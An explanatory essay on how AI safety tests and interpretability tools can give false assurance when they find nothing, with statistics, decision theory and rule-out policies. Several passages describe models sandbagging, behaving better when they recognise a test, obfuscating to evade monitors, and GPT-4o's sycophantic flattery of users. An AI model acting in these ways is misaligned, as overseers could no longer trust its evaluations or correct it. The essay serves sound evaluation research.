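# How AI safety tests and interpretability tools can be designed so that finding nothing is not mistaken for safety

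## What is false assurance, and why can a test that finds nothing mislead?

AI developers, governments and independent groups test new AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, mostly before release, and often find nothing. False assurance occurs when people become more confident in a model's safety than the result justifies and act on that confidence, for instance by relaxing a safeguard. The model may be harmless, but a poor test can also find nothing in a dangerous one.

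Google DeepMind made this inference in a published argument in 2025. It argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The company reasoned that a model would need two abilities to do such harm. It would have to match the most skilled humans at acting unnoticed, and it would need situational awareness, which is roughly an understanding of what it is and the circumstances it runs in. DeepMind tested the model on tasks that stood in for these abilities. The model did poorly, so the company concluded that the model lacked the ability to cause such harm.

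*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on this argument. They commended its clear structure, but objected that DeepMind had not shown that the model was performing as well as it could, that the situational-awareness tasks were narrow, and that outsiders could not tell which tools and how much memory the deployed system would have. They could not establish whether DeepMind had used the argument in its release decision, so this is not a proven instance of false assurance. But the argument does depend on the inference that a model that failed these tasks cannot do this harm, and that inference can create false assurance.

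### Basic terms

An evaluation is a test in which people give a model tasks or situations and score what it does. Red-teaming is a looser form of evaluation in which a group plays the adversary and searches for weaknesses, adapting its attempts to the system. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, beyond observing what they output. One common interpretability tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads a property such as deception from a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer. Developers also monitor a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers or acts.

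An evaluation or inspection has a negative result when it does not find the dangerous capability or behaviour it was meant to detect. That result creates false assurance only if it makes people more confident in safety than the evidence justifies, and confident enough to change what they do, so a misleading test report that nobody acts on does not count.

A capability test checks whether a model can do something, such as write a working cyberattack, while a propensity test checks whether it would do so given the opportunity. The results can differ, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that a demonstrated ability is little guide to when a system will attempt the task or how reliably it will succeed. Many company safety policies rely on capability tests. They set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards, and a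 negative result means the model appears to be below it.

### What a failed task shows

A model that breaks into a test server has shown that it can. If it fails, it may be unable to, or it may have needed a better prompt, a debugger or more attempts. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, using prompts, tools, fine-tuning and repeated attempts.

Let s(e) be a model's score under elicitation e, c the best score that any elicitation could reach, and T the danger threshold. Because c is at least s(e), if s(e) reaches T, then c does too. If s(e) falls short of T, c could still be on either side of it. To show that c is below T, the testers also need a limit g on how much a better elicitation could add to the score, with s(e) + g less than T, and the test does not provide that limit.

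Barnett and Thiergart (2024) make the same point in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, arguing that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. Their main example suggests how large g can be. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common class of memory error. A project called Naptime then gave the same model new scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps. With this scaffolding, the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. GPT-4 Turbo is long superseded, but the example is still relevant because it concerns how models are tested.

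### How a problem can escape a test

Weak elicitation is one cause of a misleading negative, and it can result from something as simple as how a prompt is formatted. CeSIA's *Limitations*, a textbook section on evaluation, cites research in which trivial changes to the format of a prompt's worked examples changed performance by up to 76 percent. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic under-elicit their models in their own tests and publish too little for outsiders to judge how badly.

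Testers may also run too few trials. A behaviour that appears once in ten thousand runs will not appear at all in about nine out of ten test campaigns of a thousand runs each. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) shows formally that rare triggers limit how accurately testers can estimate risk when they see only inputs and outputs. If they can expect to meet the conditions that trigger unsafe behaviour only about once or less during testing, their estimate has a minimum error that even well-chosen questions cannot remove. Time limits matter too. When the American and British AI safety institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, they called their findings preliminary because the testing period was short and their resources were finite.

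A test can also miss a problem because it uses the wrong tasks, or the right tasks under the wrong conditions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, so a multiple-choice test may misdescribe a model that will answer freely or act through tools. Testers can also omit a danger because they don't know to look for it. Barnett and Thiergart imagine a language model that has also learned from genomic data and can spot biological threats that no human tester thought to ask about. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* uses K_relevant for the set of behaviours and capabilities that matter in the intended use, and K_assessed for the set that evaluation has adequately characterised. A clean result covers the intended use only if K_assessed contains all of K_relevant, and testers cannot list everything in K_relevant.

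A test result can also be correct at first and become outdated when someone fine-tunes the model, connects it to new tools or puts more into its prompt. According to CeSIA, Google's Gemini could translate from Kalamang, a language with about a hundred speakers, after researchers gave it a grammar book and a dictionary. Without the two books, it would have failed a translation test. Barnett and Thiergart worry that a model lacking one component of a harmful skill could similarly pick it up from material in its context.

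A test can miss a problem because of how the model behaves while being tested. One cause is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Experimenters have already produced this in controlled settings. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) sets out conditions under which sandbagging leaves no trace in the model's behaviour, so that only a wider range of tests or a source of information outside the model's control could expose it. Developers also have a motive to keep scores low, since a high score may bring extra oversight and cost. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make results misleading even if the model hides no skill. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a propensity test shows little beyond how it behaves under observation. Bengio, Clare and colleagues say in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models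 now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before deployment.

Tools that examine a model's internals avoid some of these problems but have others. A probe may detect the wrong signal. Suppose researchers train one on examples of honest and dishonest answers, and the dishonest examples all happen to share a certain tone. The probe may learn to detect that tone instead of dishonesty, in which case it will perform well in the laboratory but miss deception in a different tone.

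Training can also make a working monitor unreliable. If developers reward a model for not triggering the monitor, the model can learn either to stop misbehaving or to obfuscate, which means changing its text or activations so that the monitor misses the misbehaviour. Some researchers therefore want a held-out monitor, which checks the result of training without influencing it.

### The assumptions behind a negative conclusion

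Developers increasingly write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Barnett and Thiergart find that these arguments often share two premises. The first is that a model that does not show a capability in evaluations probably cannot use it to do harm. The second is that weaker "precursor" capabilities will appear before the dangerous ones, so a test that finds nothing today also covers the somewhat stronger model of a few months from now. The second premise fails if the dangerous capability follows the precursor before the next test, or if both appear together because they have a common cause.

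They argue that how serious this is depends on who might do the harm. If the worry is misuse by people, testers only need to be better than the attackers at getting dangerous help out of the model. But if the worry is a misaligned system acting on its own, testers are competing with the system itself, which may be able to use abilities that no human has found a way to elicit. Fine-tuning can bring out some hidden skills, but it needs examples of good performance, and there are none for a skill that no human has. "Honeypots", which are staged chances to misbehave without apparent risk of detection, can reveal a bad propensity if the model misbehaves. If it doesn't, it may be well behaved, or it may have recognized the test.

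In an extreme case, imagine two systems answering a fixed set of questions meant to reveal whether a model could help build a biological weapon. The first is a look-up table that holds only a correct, dangerous answer to each question in the set. It scores as highly capable, although it cannot answer any other question. The second system checks whether an input belongs to the test set. If it does, the system passes the input to a harmless sub-component, which returns a failing answer. Otherwise, the system uses its full ability. On the test, this system looks the same as a model that knows nothing about weapons.

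Neither system is realistic, and nobody claims that current models work this way. But the test record cannot rule out the second one, because the record would look exactly the same. Experience that models have generalised from one set of questions to another helps only a little, since that experience is itself a finite set of tests. Ruling the system out requires the belief that models treat test questions much as they treat other questions. That belief may be well founded, but it has to come from somewhere other than the test, and someone who doubts it can accept every score in the report and reject the conclusion. The look-up table also shows that a positive result proves an ability only on the inputs tested, so extending it to other inputs requires an assumption too.

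### Negative results as evidence

Negative results rest on assumptions, but so does every empirical conclusion, and that is no reason to discard them. A negative result is evidence that a model lacks a capability if the result would be more likely from an incapable model than from a capable one. The reviewers of the DeepMind case applied this criterion to its stealth tests. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, and weak support to the broader claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment.

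Some negative results are strong evidence of safety. If expert testers have a version of the model without safety training, can fine-tune it for the dangerous task, and have better tools than any plausible attacker, but still get no useful help from it, a less well-equipped attacker will probably get none either. Barnett and Thiergart accept this reasoning in principle for misuse, though they doubt that current evaluations meet the standard, and they add that it no longer holds if someone steals the model's weights. They say that a failed elicitation is not strong evidence "on its own", which seems right. It could still be strong evidence when combined with good reasons to think the elicitation was thorough.

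Imperfect tools can also be more useful in combination. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, despite its title, defends interpretability as a source of "de-correlated signal" because its mistakes differ from those of behavioural tests, which makes it harder for a deceptive model to pass both. The value of a single negative result depends mainly on the test's sensitivity, the probability that it reports a problem when there is one. Specificity is the probability that it reports nothing when there is no problem. Evaluators can estimate sensitivity with positive controls, which are cases with a known problem that the test should find. Without some such check, they can't tell how much a negative result is worth.

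### Effects on decisions

Bengio and colleagues observe that companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on evaluations. A misleading negative result can therefore do real damage, though the evidence that this has happened is uneven.

The clearest documented case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's standard evaluations had looked good and a small trial group had liked the model, but no deployment evaluation measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the behaviour felt slightly off, the one warning that might have stopped the release, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and launched the update.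 It began to withdraw the update within days and later described the launch as "the wrong call".

A later case involved a misleading negative result but less false assurance. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed and that emerged during internal use of a model built for long-running tasks. Because the company had kept access limited and monitored, it could pause use and write new tests.

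The evidence that false assurance leads companies to drop safeguards is indirect. Around the start of 2025, Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told the news outlet Transformer that companies implicitly relied on low benchmark scores to justify treating their models as safe. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* calls this the "safety-through-incompetence argument". During 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If the tests had ruled this out, the companies would not have had that reason to add safeguards. It is reasonable to infer that a false negative could leave a dangerous model under-protected, but any claim that this has happened is conjecture.

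The effect on research is even more speculative. Barez and colleagues warn that mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal mechanisms, can lead to false confidence based on partial or incorrect understanding, and to misallocated resources. A tool that appears to certify models as safe could draw money and researchers away from other methods. To show that this had happened, someone would have to know what those researchers would otherwise have done.

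## How much should a negative result change our confidence?

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change. Let p be the probability, before the test, that a model is dangerous. Let s now stand for the test's sensitivity and c for its specificity. A dangerous model produces a negative result with probability 1 − s, and a harmless model does so with probability c. After a negative result, the probability that the model is dangerous is

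posterior = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c].

The numerator is the chance that the model is dangerous and the test misses it. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that the model is harmless and the test finds nothing.

If p is 0.2 and c is 0.95, then out of 100 models, 20 are dangerous and 80 are harmless, and 76 of the harmless ones pass the test. If s is 0.9, two dangerous models also pass, so a model that passes has a 2 in 78 chance of being dangerous, or about 2.6%. If s is 0.3, 14 dangerous models pass, and the chance is 14 in 90, or about 15.6%. The same negative result should therefore reduce our concern much more when s is 0.9 than when it is 0.3.

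If s were only 0.05, dangerous and harmless models would pass equally often, and a negative result would leave the probability of danger at 20%. Specificity matters much less here. Lowering c from 0.95 to 0.8 while keeping s at 0.9 raises the probability of danger after a negative result only from 2.6% to 3.0%, though it would cause many more false alarms.

The posterior depends heavily on the prior, p. With s at 0.9, a prior of 0.5 gives a posterior of 9.5%, and a prior of 0.02 gives 0.2%. Nobody has measured p for a new frontier model, and we should expect it to differ between models. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, accepts that capability tests can support a good argument that a weak system is not capable enough to be unacceptably unsafe, but it says confidence in that argument should fall as test results approach the danger threshold. A model that scores just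 under the threshold has a higher p, and its test probably has a lower s, since slightly better elicitation could raise the score past the threshold.

### Repeating a weak test

An evaluator with a weak test can repeat it or run several similar tests. This works well if the tests miss dangerous models independently of one another. Ten negative results from independent tests with a sensitivity of 0.3 would reduce a prior of 20% to about 1.2%.

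But tests of one kind may all fail for the same reason. Suppose the evaluator thinks s is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0, and is the same for every test of that kind. For example, the tests might all work, or the model might recognise all of them and hide its ability. One negative result then reduces the probability of danger from 20% to about 12.6%, and a second reduces it only to about 12.3%. If a dangerous model has passed one test, the odds are ten to one that these tests cannot detect it, in which case it will pass the next one too.

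An evaluator who used the average sensitivity of 0.45 and treated the tests as independent would put the probability of danger at 7.7% after two negative results and 1.6% after five. The correct figure after five is 13.9%, which is higher than after one. The probability rises because a harmless model occasionally sets off a false alarm, while a model that evades every test never does, so a long run of clean results becomes slightly suspicious. This rise depends on false alarms occurring at random from test to test. If a given harmless model either always sets off the alarm or never does, the probability instead settles at about 11.6%. In both cases, more testing of the same kind does not bring the probability close to zero.

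A test of a different kind helps more. If the second test is equally uncertain but its blind spot is independent of the first one's, two negative results do bring the probability down to 7.7%. The case for combining interpretability tools with behavioural tests depends on this independence, so it weakens to the extent that the same cause can make both miss a problem.

### How many trials a clean record needs

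Even a test without blind spots can miss a rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves at a rate q and the trials are independent, n trials will all be clean with probability (1 − q)^n. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) shows that n clean trials therefore support the claim that the rate is below q, with an error probability of at most α, when (1 − q)^n ≤ α. For α = 0.05, the upper bound on the rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces its use in emergency medicine, where researchers want to know how common a complication might be when no patient has yet had it.

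A thousand clean trials therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of up to 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. We can also use these figures in Bayes' rule. For a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs, 1,000 trials have a sensitivity of about 0.095. If the test never raises a false alarm, a clean record reduces a 20% prior probability that the model has the behaviour only to 18.4%, while 30,000 clean trials would reduce it to about 1.2%.

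The 95% in such a bound means that if the true rate were at or above the bound, a record this clean would occur at most 5% of the time. The probability that this particular model's rate is below the bound also depends on p, so it need not be 95%.

Standard software can hide the uncertainty completely. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) notes that the ordinary bootstrap and Student intervals, two common ways to calculate error bars, can shrink to [0, 0] when every observation is zero. A reader might take "0% ± 0%" for a very precise finding, when the interval has no width only because the observations didn't vary. Exact binomial bounds avoid this problem, as do methods that account for the range of values an observation could have had.

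### Testing the claim that a capability is absent

An ordinary significance test assumes there is no effect unless the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. A safety evaluator who used such a test could "find no evidence of danger" simply by collecting very little data. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, published through ICML) reverses the starting assumption. The evaluator assumes that the model's true success rate is at or above a safety threshold, and concludes that it is below the threshold only if k successes in n independent trials would be improbably few at such a rate. The test is one-sided because only a rate at or above the threshold counts against the claim of safety.

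If the threshold is 1% and the error limit is 5%, an evaluator who accepts only a clean record needs 299 trials. With 30 trials, a model exactly at the threshold would produce a clean record 74% of the time, so no outcome could support the claim.

The power of such a test is the probability that it clears a model whose true rate is below the threshold. The 299-trial design clears a model with a true rate of 0.1% about 74% of the time. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives a calculated chance of only about 22% that the same rule clears a model with a true rate of 0.5%, which is closer to the threshold. With more trials, the evaluator can allow an occasional success. If the test uses 473 trials and allows one success, the error limit is still 5%, but the chance of clearing the model with a 0.1% rate rises to 92%.

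Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a sequential procedure, in which the evaluator checks the results after each trial instead of fixing n in advance. The evaluator compares how probable the results would be at the dangerous rate and at a specified lower rate, and stops when the ratio passes a preset limit. They report that the procedure cuts the average number of trials by as much as 40% for a model that lacks the capability, without weakening the guarantees. At a 1% threshold, however, an evaluator needs at least 299 trials without a success to clear a model under any stopping rule, because a model with a 1% success rate would get through any smaller number of trials without a success more than 5% of the time.

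Evaluators usually test for several dangers at once, which gives them more chances to make an error. If ten capabilities were all exactly at their thresholds, and an evaluator tested each independently with a 5% error limit, the chance of wrongly clearing at least one would be 40%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt two standard corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the error limit by the number of capabilities, so each of the ten needs 528 clean trials instead of 299. The Simes correction ranks the results and applies a less severe limit to all but the strongest, though its guarantee depends on how the tests relate to one another. A correction matters when a developer clears capabilities one at a time. If the developer claims only that all ten are below their thresholds, and would give up that claim if any test failed, the chance of wrongly making it stays within 5% without a correction.

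Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied these tools to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The developers may have been right about their models, but the trials could not have established it. Other AI evaluations often neglect statistics too. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* reports that only 16% of the reviewed benchmark studies used statistical methods when comparing models.

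### When the trials are not independent

All of these sample sizes depend on the trials being independent and representative of the conditions of use. A model that can recognise a test breaks both assumptions. If it sandbags on every hacking test, a possibility that Barnett and Thiergart raise, 30,000 failures reveal no more about its ability than one. The 3/n bound may still be correct for the model's success rate in tests, but the evaluator can no longer use that rate to predict what the model would do in use.

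Dependence can also mislead evaluators when they divide a long task into parts. An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps. Testing one on a complete dangerous task is expensive, and the agent nearly always fails. Evaluators therefore split the task into milestones, start the agent from a prepared state at each one, and combine the results. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what a record with no successes in such tests implies about a campaign of many attempts. The answer depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails.

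One reanalysis uses a published record in which two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. It tests whether the record can show, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record supports that claim for campaigns of up to 185 attempts, each attempt being one try at one milestone. If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, the record supports the claim for only 10 attempts. An intruder who still has a stolen password after a later step fails is closer to the second case.

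Whether a failure erases progress matters more as the number of attempts grows. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate the evidence needed to show that the risk stays below 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts at a four-milestone task. They find that this requires about 1,200 clean responses if a failure erases all progress, and about 16 million if it erases none.

Both results assume that at every point in deployment, whatever has happened so far, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone is no higher than it was in the test. The tests cannot check this assumption, and it is not enough for it to hold on average. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give the example of a hidden factor that is present in a fraction r of campaigns and makes every attempt succeed when it is present. Two milestones tested separately then each have a success rate of r. Multiplying the rates gives r² for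 the whole task, but the true chance is r, because the same factor makes the agent pass both milestones. If r is 1%, multiplying understates the agent's chance of completing the task by a factor of 100.

Almost all of the apparent strength of the Gemini evidence comes from this condition. With it, forty clean responses imply that a single uninterrupted run through all four milestones succeeds at most about once in 16,600 tries. If the outcomes could depend on one another in any way, a result from the engineering literature that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite would give a bound of only about 9%, much the same as forty failures at the whole task would give.

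### Estimating behaviours too rare to observe

Running thirty thousand trials may be practical when each is a short question, but not when each is a task that takes an agent hours. For some dangers, even a rate of 1 in 10,000 would be far too high. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate how often a rare behaviour occurs without waiting to see it.

Evaluation sets contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) addresses this mismatch by measuring each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. An ordinary test records a single refusal as a zero, but the same query might produce a harmful answer once in a thousand responses. Even if 100,000 queries each have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful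 answer, the chance of at least one such answer is about 63%.

Their forecast uses the ten queries in the evaluation set with the highest elicitation probabilities. They transform these probabilities to a scale on which extreme values should fall roughly on a straight line against the logarithm of the number of queries, then fit a line and extend it to the size of the deployment. In experiments on Anthropic models from 2024, 86% of the misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true risk.

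The direction of the errors also matters, because underestimates give developers a false sense of security, as Jones and colleagues point out. Their method improves on counting zeros, but in the main misuse experiment it still underestimated the worst query's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. The experiments also covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the evaluation set. Both were drawn from the same kinds of query, which would no longer be true if an attacker adapted to the model.

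Another approach makes the rare event more common, then corrects for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, in which evaluators build an unsafe version of the model, sample harmful outputs from it, and weight each one by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), one such method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for harmful outputs with probabilities around 1 in 10,000. It is difficult to build an unsafe version that fails in the same ways as the original. If the unsafe version never produces some type of harmful output, the estimate can omit that type and give the evaluators another misleading negative.

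Other researchers steer sampling towards rare outputs in stages. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) does this with a technique adapted from physics, which it applies to the model's internal activations because text can't be changed gradually. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) compares several estimators using 14,336 samples. Its reference value, from 1,048,576 direct samples, is a 1.24 in 100,000 chance of the toxic output being studied. At that rate, an evaluator who drew only 14,336 direct samples would see no toxic output about 84% of the time.

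These methods make it easier to measure how often a model does something under test conditions, but they do not help if the model detects that it is being tested.

### How a test can do net harm

Whether a weak test is better than no test depends on what people do with the result. Suppose that keeping safeguards on a model causes a loss of C = 10, in any unit, and that releasing a dangerous model without them causes a loss of L = 100. Assume for simplicity that the safeguards are fully effective. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, a developer who wants to minimise the expected loss should keep the safeguards whenever pL exceeds C. With p at 0.2, pL is 20, so a developer without a test keeps the safeguards and loses 10.

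Suppose the developer runs a test with a specificity of 0.95, keeping the safeguards after a positive result and dropping them after a negative one. If s is 0.9, the test is positive 22% of the time, so the safeguards have an expected cost of 2.2. In another 2% of cases, the model is dangerous and the test misses it, which adds an expected loss of 2.0. The total is 4.2, compared with 10 without the test. If s is 0.3, the expected cost of safeguards falls to 1.0, but the test misses a dangerous model in 14% of cases. The total is then 15.0, which is worse than not testing.

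| Sensitivity | Probability of danger after a negative result | Expected loss if a negative result always ends the safeguards | Expected loss if the developer reads the result correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.6% | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| about 0.58 | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 15.6% | 15.0 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 20% | 19.5 | 10 |

The break-even point is a sensitivity of about 0.58. At that value, the probability of danger after a negative result is exactly C/L, or 10%, so keeping and dropping the safeguards cost the same. In general, the break-even sensitivity is

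s* = 1 − C(1 − p)c / [p(L − C)].

It rises with the stakes, reaching about 0.96 if L is 1,000.

In the same model, treating related tests as independent increases the expected loss. Suppose, as before, that an evaluator thinks s is either 0.9 or 0 for every test of a kind. After two negative results the probability of danger is 12.3%, which is above 10%, so the safeguards should stay. An evaluator who assumed independence would calculate 7.7% and drop them. A policy of dropping them after two negative results has an expected loss of 11.9, which is again worse than having no tests.

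The model is deliberately simple. Real safeguards are only partly effective, which weakens the case for keeping them. If they prevented half of the harm, they would save 10 and cost 10 even before any test. We also don't know L for a catastrophe to within a factor of ten. But whatever the exact numbers, a test does harm when it leads people to give up a precaution that the evidence still justifies.

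### Good's theorem and the cost of misreading

The last column of the table never goes above 10, which illustrates a general result. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent who maximises expected utility never does worse on average by making a free observation before choosing than by choosing at once. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reconstructs the proof and identifies its forerunners as an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and L. J. Savage's work of 1954.

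Suppose an agent must choose an act j when the true state of the world i is one of several. Let u(i, j) be the utility of act j in state i, and let k index the possible results of the observation. Define f(j, k), the contribution of result k to the expected utility of act j, as the sum over all states i of P(state i) × P(result k, given state i) × u(i, j). An agent who chooses now must pick the same act whatever the result would have been, so its highest expected utility is the maximum over j of the sum of f(j, k) over k. An agent who looks first can pick the best act for each result, so its highest expected utility is the sum over k of the maximum of f(j, k) over j. The second quantity can't be smaller than the first, because an agent who looks first can still choose the same act every time.

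With a sensitivity of 0.3, a negative result contributes an expected loss of 9 if the developer keeps the safeguards and 14 if the developer drops them. A positive result contributes 1 or 6, respectively. Keeping the safeguards is better after either result, so the lowest total expected loss is 10, the same as without the test. With a sensitivity of 0.9, a negative result contributes 7.8 if the developer keeps the safeguards and 2 if the developer drops them, so the result should change the decision. Torsell explains that getting the test result before deciding reduces expected loss unless one act is best whatever the result. A weak test that the developer interprets correctly therefore leaves the expected loss unchanged at worst. The extra loss of 5 in the third row of the table comes entirely from treating a negative result from a test with a sensitivity of 0.3 as strong enough to justify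 dropping the safeguards.

Good's theorem does not show that every safety test is worth running, because it applies only when information is free, and testing takes money and time. It also assumes that the same agent reads the result and makes the decision. In AI development, one team may run the test, an executive with a launch date may read the summary, and the public may be harmed if the decision is wrong. A result also has no value in Good's sense if it cannot change a decision, and outside pressure can prevent it from doing so. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a theoretical model of such testing, identifies competition between laboratories as a barrier that can stop people from acting even on a high-quality estimate.

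Philosophers disagree about how far Good's theorem extends. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, generalised it to agents who learn something without becoming certain of it, as readers of evaluation reports usually do. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that the theorem may be false and that the better advice is to make one's act depend on the answer to a question. On their view, looking first is rational only when it is a way of doing this. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the general conclusion "clearly false" and examines the presuppositions of the proof. Ahmed and Salow's advice is useful for a release decision even to someone who accepts Good's proof. The developer wants the safeguards to depend on whether the model is dangerous, but a test with low sensitivity makes them depend on something else, such as whether the evaluators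 found a good prompt.

The theorem also assumes that the agent has a definite probability for everything relevant, including the quality of the test. A developer who thinks that s is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9 can use the average, 0.6, when acting on a single result. That is just above the break-even point, so dropping the safeguards after a negative result gives an expected loss of 9.6, slightly less than with no test. But the developer may have no good reason to weight the two values equally, and may be able to say only that s is somewhere between them. Philosophers call such a belief an imprecise credence. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not generalise to agents with imprecise credences, under the plausible decision theories for handling them.

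If the developer's range for s runs from 0.3 to 0.9, a policy of dropping the safeguards after a negative result could be worth anything from a loss of 5.0 to a gain of 5.8. The break-even value of s, 0.58, falls within that range, so the developer can't tell whether the policy would produce a gain or a loss. More negative results from the same test will not settle this, because they could come from a good test on a harmless model or from a test that misses the danger in a harmful one. The developer needs separate evidence about s, such as results from positive controls. Without it, the calculation does not support dropping the safeguards.

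## What does it mean to report that a danger "cannot be ruled out"?

A developer that does not know how sensitive its tests are still has to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. Some developers have adopted a rule-out standard, which means they apply the safeguards unless they can show that the model is below the capability threshold. If they can't show this, they report that they "cannot rule out" the danger. The more familiar report, that testers found "no evidence of dangerous capability", can truthfully describe the same results, but a developer that relies on it will usually leave the safeguards off.

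### How the rule-out standard works

As before, s(e) is a model's score under elicitation e, T is the danger threshold, and g is a limit on how much better elicitation could add to the score. Let h be a limit on how much the score could rise before the next round of tests, for instance from further training. A developer looking for evidence of danger adds safeguards when s(e) reaches T. Under a rule-out standard, the developer omits safeguards only when s(e) + g + h is less than T.

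Suppose T is 50%, g is 10 points and h is 5 points. The warning level is then 35%. A model that scores 30% could reach at most 45%, so the developer can rule the danger out. A model that scores 38% could reach 53%, so the developer applies the safeguards, although the model scored well below the threshold and may never reach it. If the developer sets both margins to zero, the two rules become identical.

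The number of trials matters in the same way. Testers who see 30 failures in 30 attempts have found no evidence of danger, but 30 attempts are far too few to rule out a 1% success rate, as the previous section showed.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set out a detailed version of the rule, which the company has since rewritten. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and all of Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2. One threshold for moving to ASL-3 was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and use them. Anthropic committed to a full assessment whenever a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully assessed, or when six months of improvements in elicitation had accumulated.

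To keep a model at ASL-2 after such an assessment, Anthropic had to do four things:

- identify the likely routes to harm, and argue convincingly that it had not missed an important one;
- run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and explain why the model failed them;
- show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get useful results from a version without safety training;
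- forecast whether more training or better elicitation would improve the results before the next assessment.

If Anthropic could not make this case, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It would apply the ASL-3 safeguards and then check that the model did not need ASL-4. In the policy, Anthropic anticipated a long period in which it could neither show that models were close to a threshold nor rule out the risk.

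The best tests for ruling out a danger are ones that any dangerous model would pass. For example, an early checkpoint in Anthropic's thresholds for automated AI research was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. If a model fails at such tasks despite good elicitation, it can't replace a researcher. If it succeeds, it may still be far from replacing one, but the company can no longer use that test to rule the danger out. A "cannot rule out" finding may therefore mean only that models now pass the easier tests.

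The margins are the weakest part of the method because nobody knows how to measure them well. In an October 2024 entry in its policy history, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer in its first policy. It could not confidently predict that far ahead with its techniques, so it relied on observations and rough predictions. Some evaluations had also left out basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several answers. Anthropic judged the resulting risk minimal, and its 2025 policy called only for informal forecasts.

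### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its *System card* for Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 covers trials of how much the models helped people trying to acquire biological weapons, red-teaming by experts, long virology tasks and attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders. Anthropic said in its announcement, which Longterm Wiki reproduces in part, that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" for Opus 4, although it had been possible for every earlier model. It cited continued improvement in the model's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge and capabilities. It did rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4 and that Sonnet 4 needed ASL-3.

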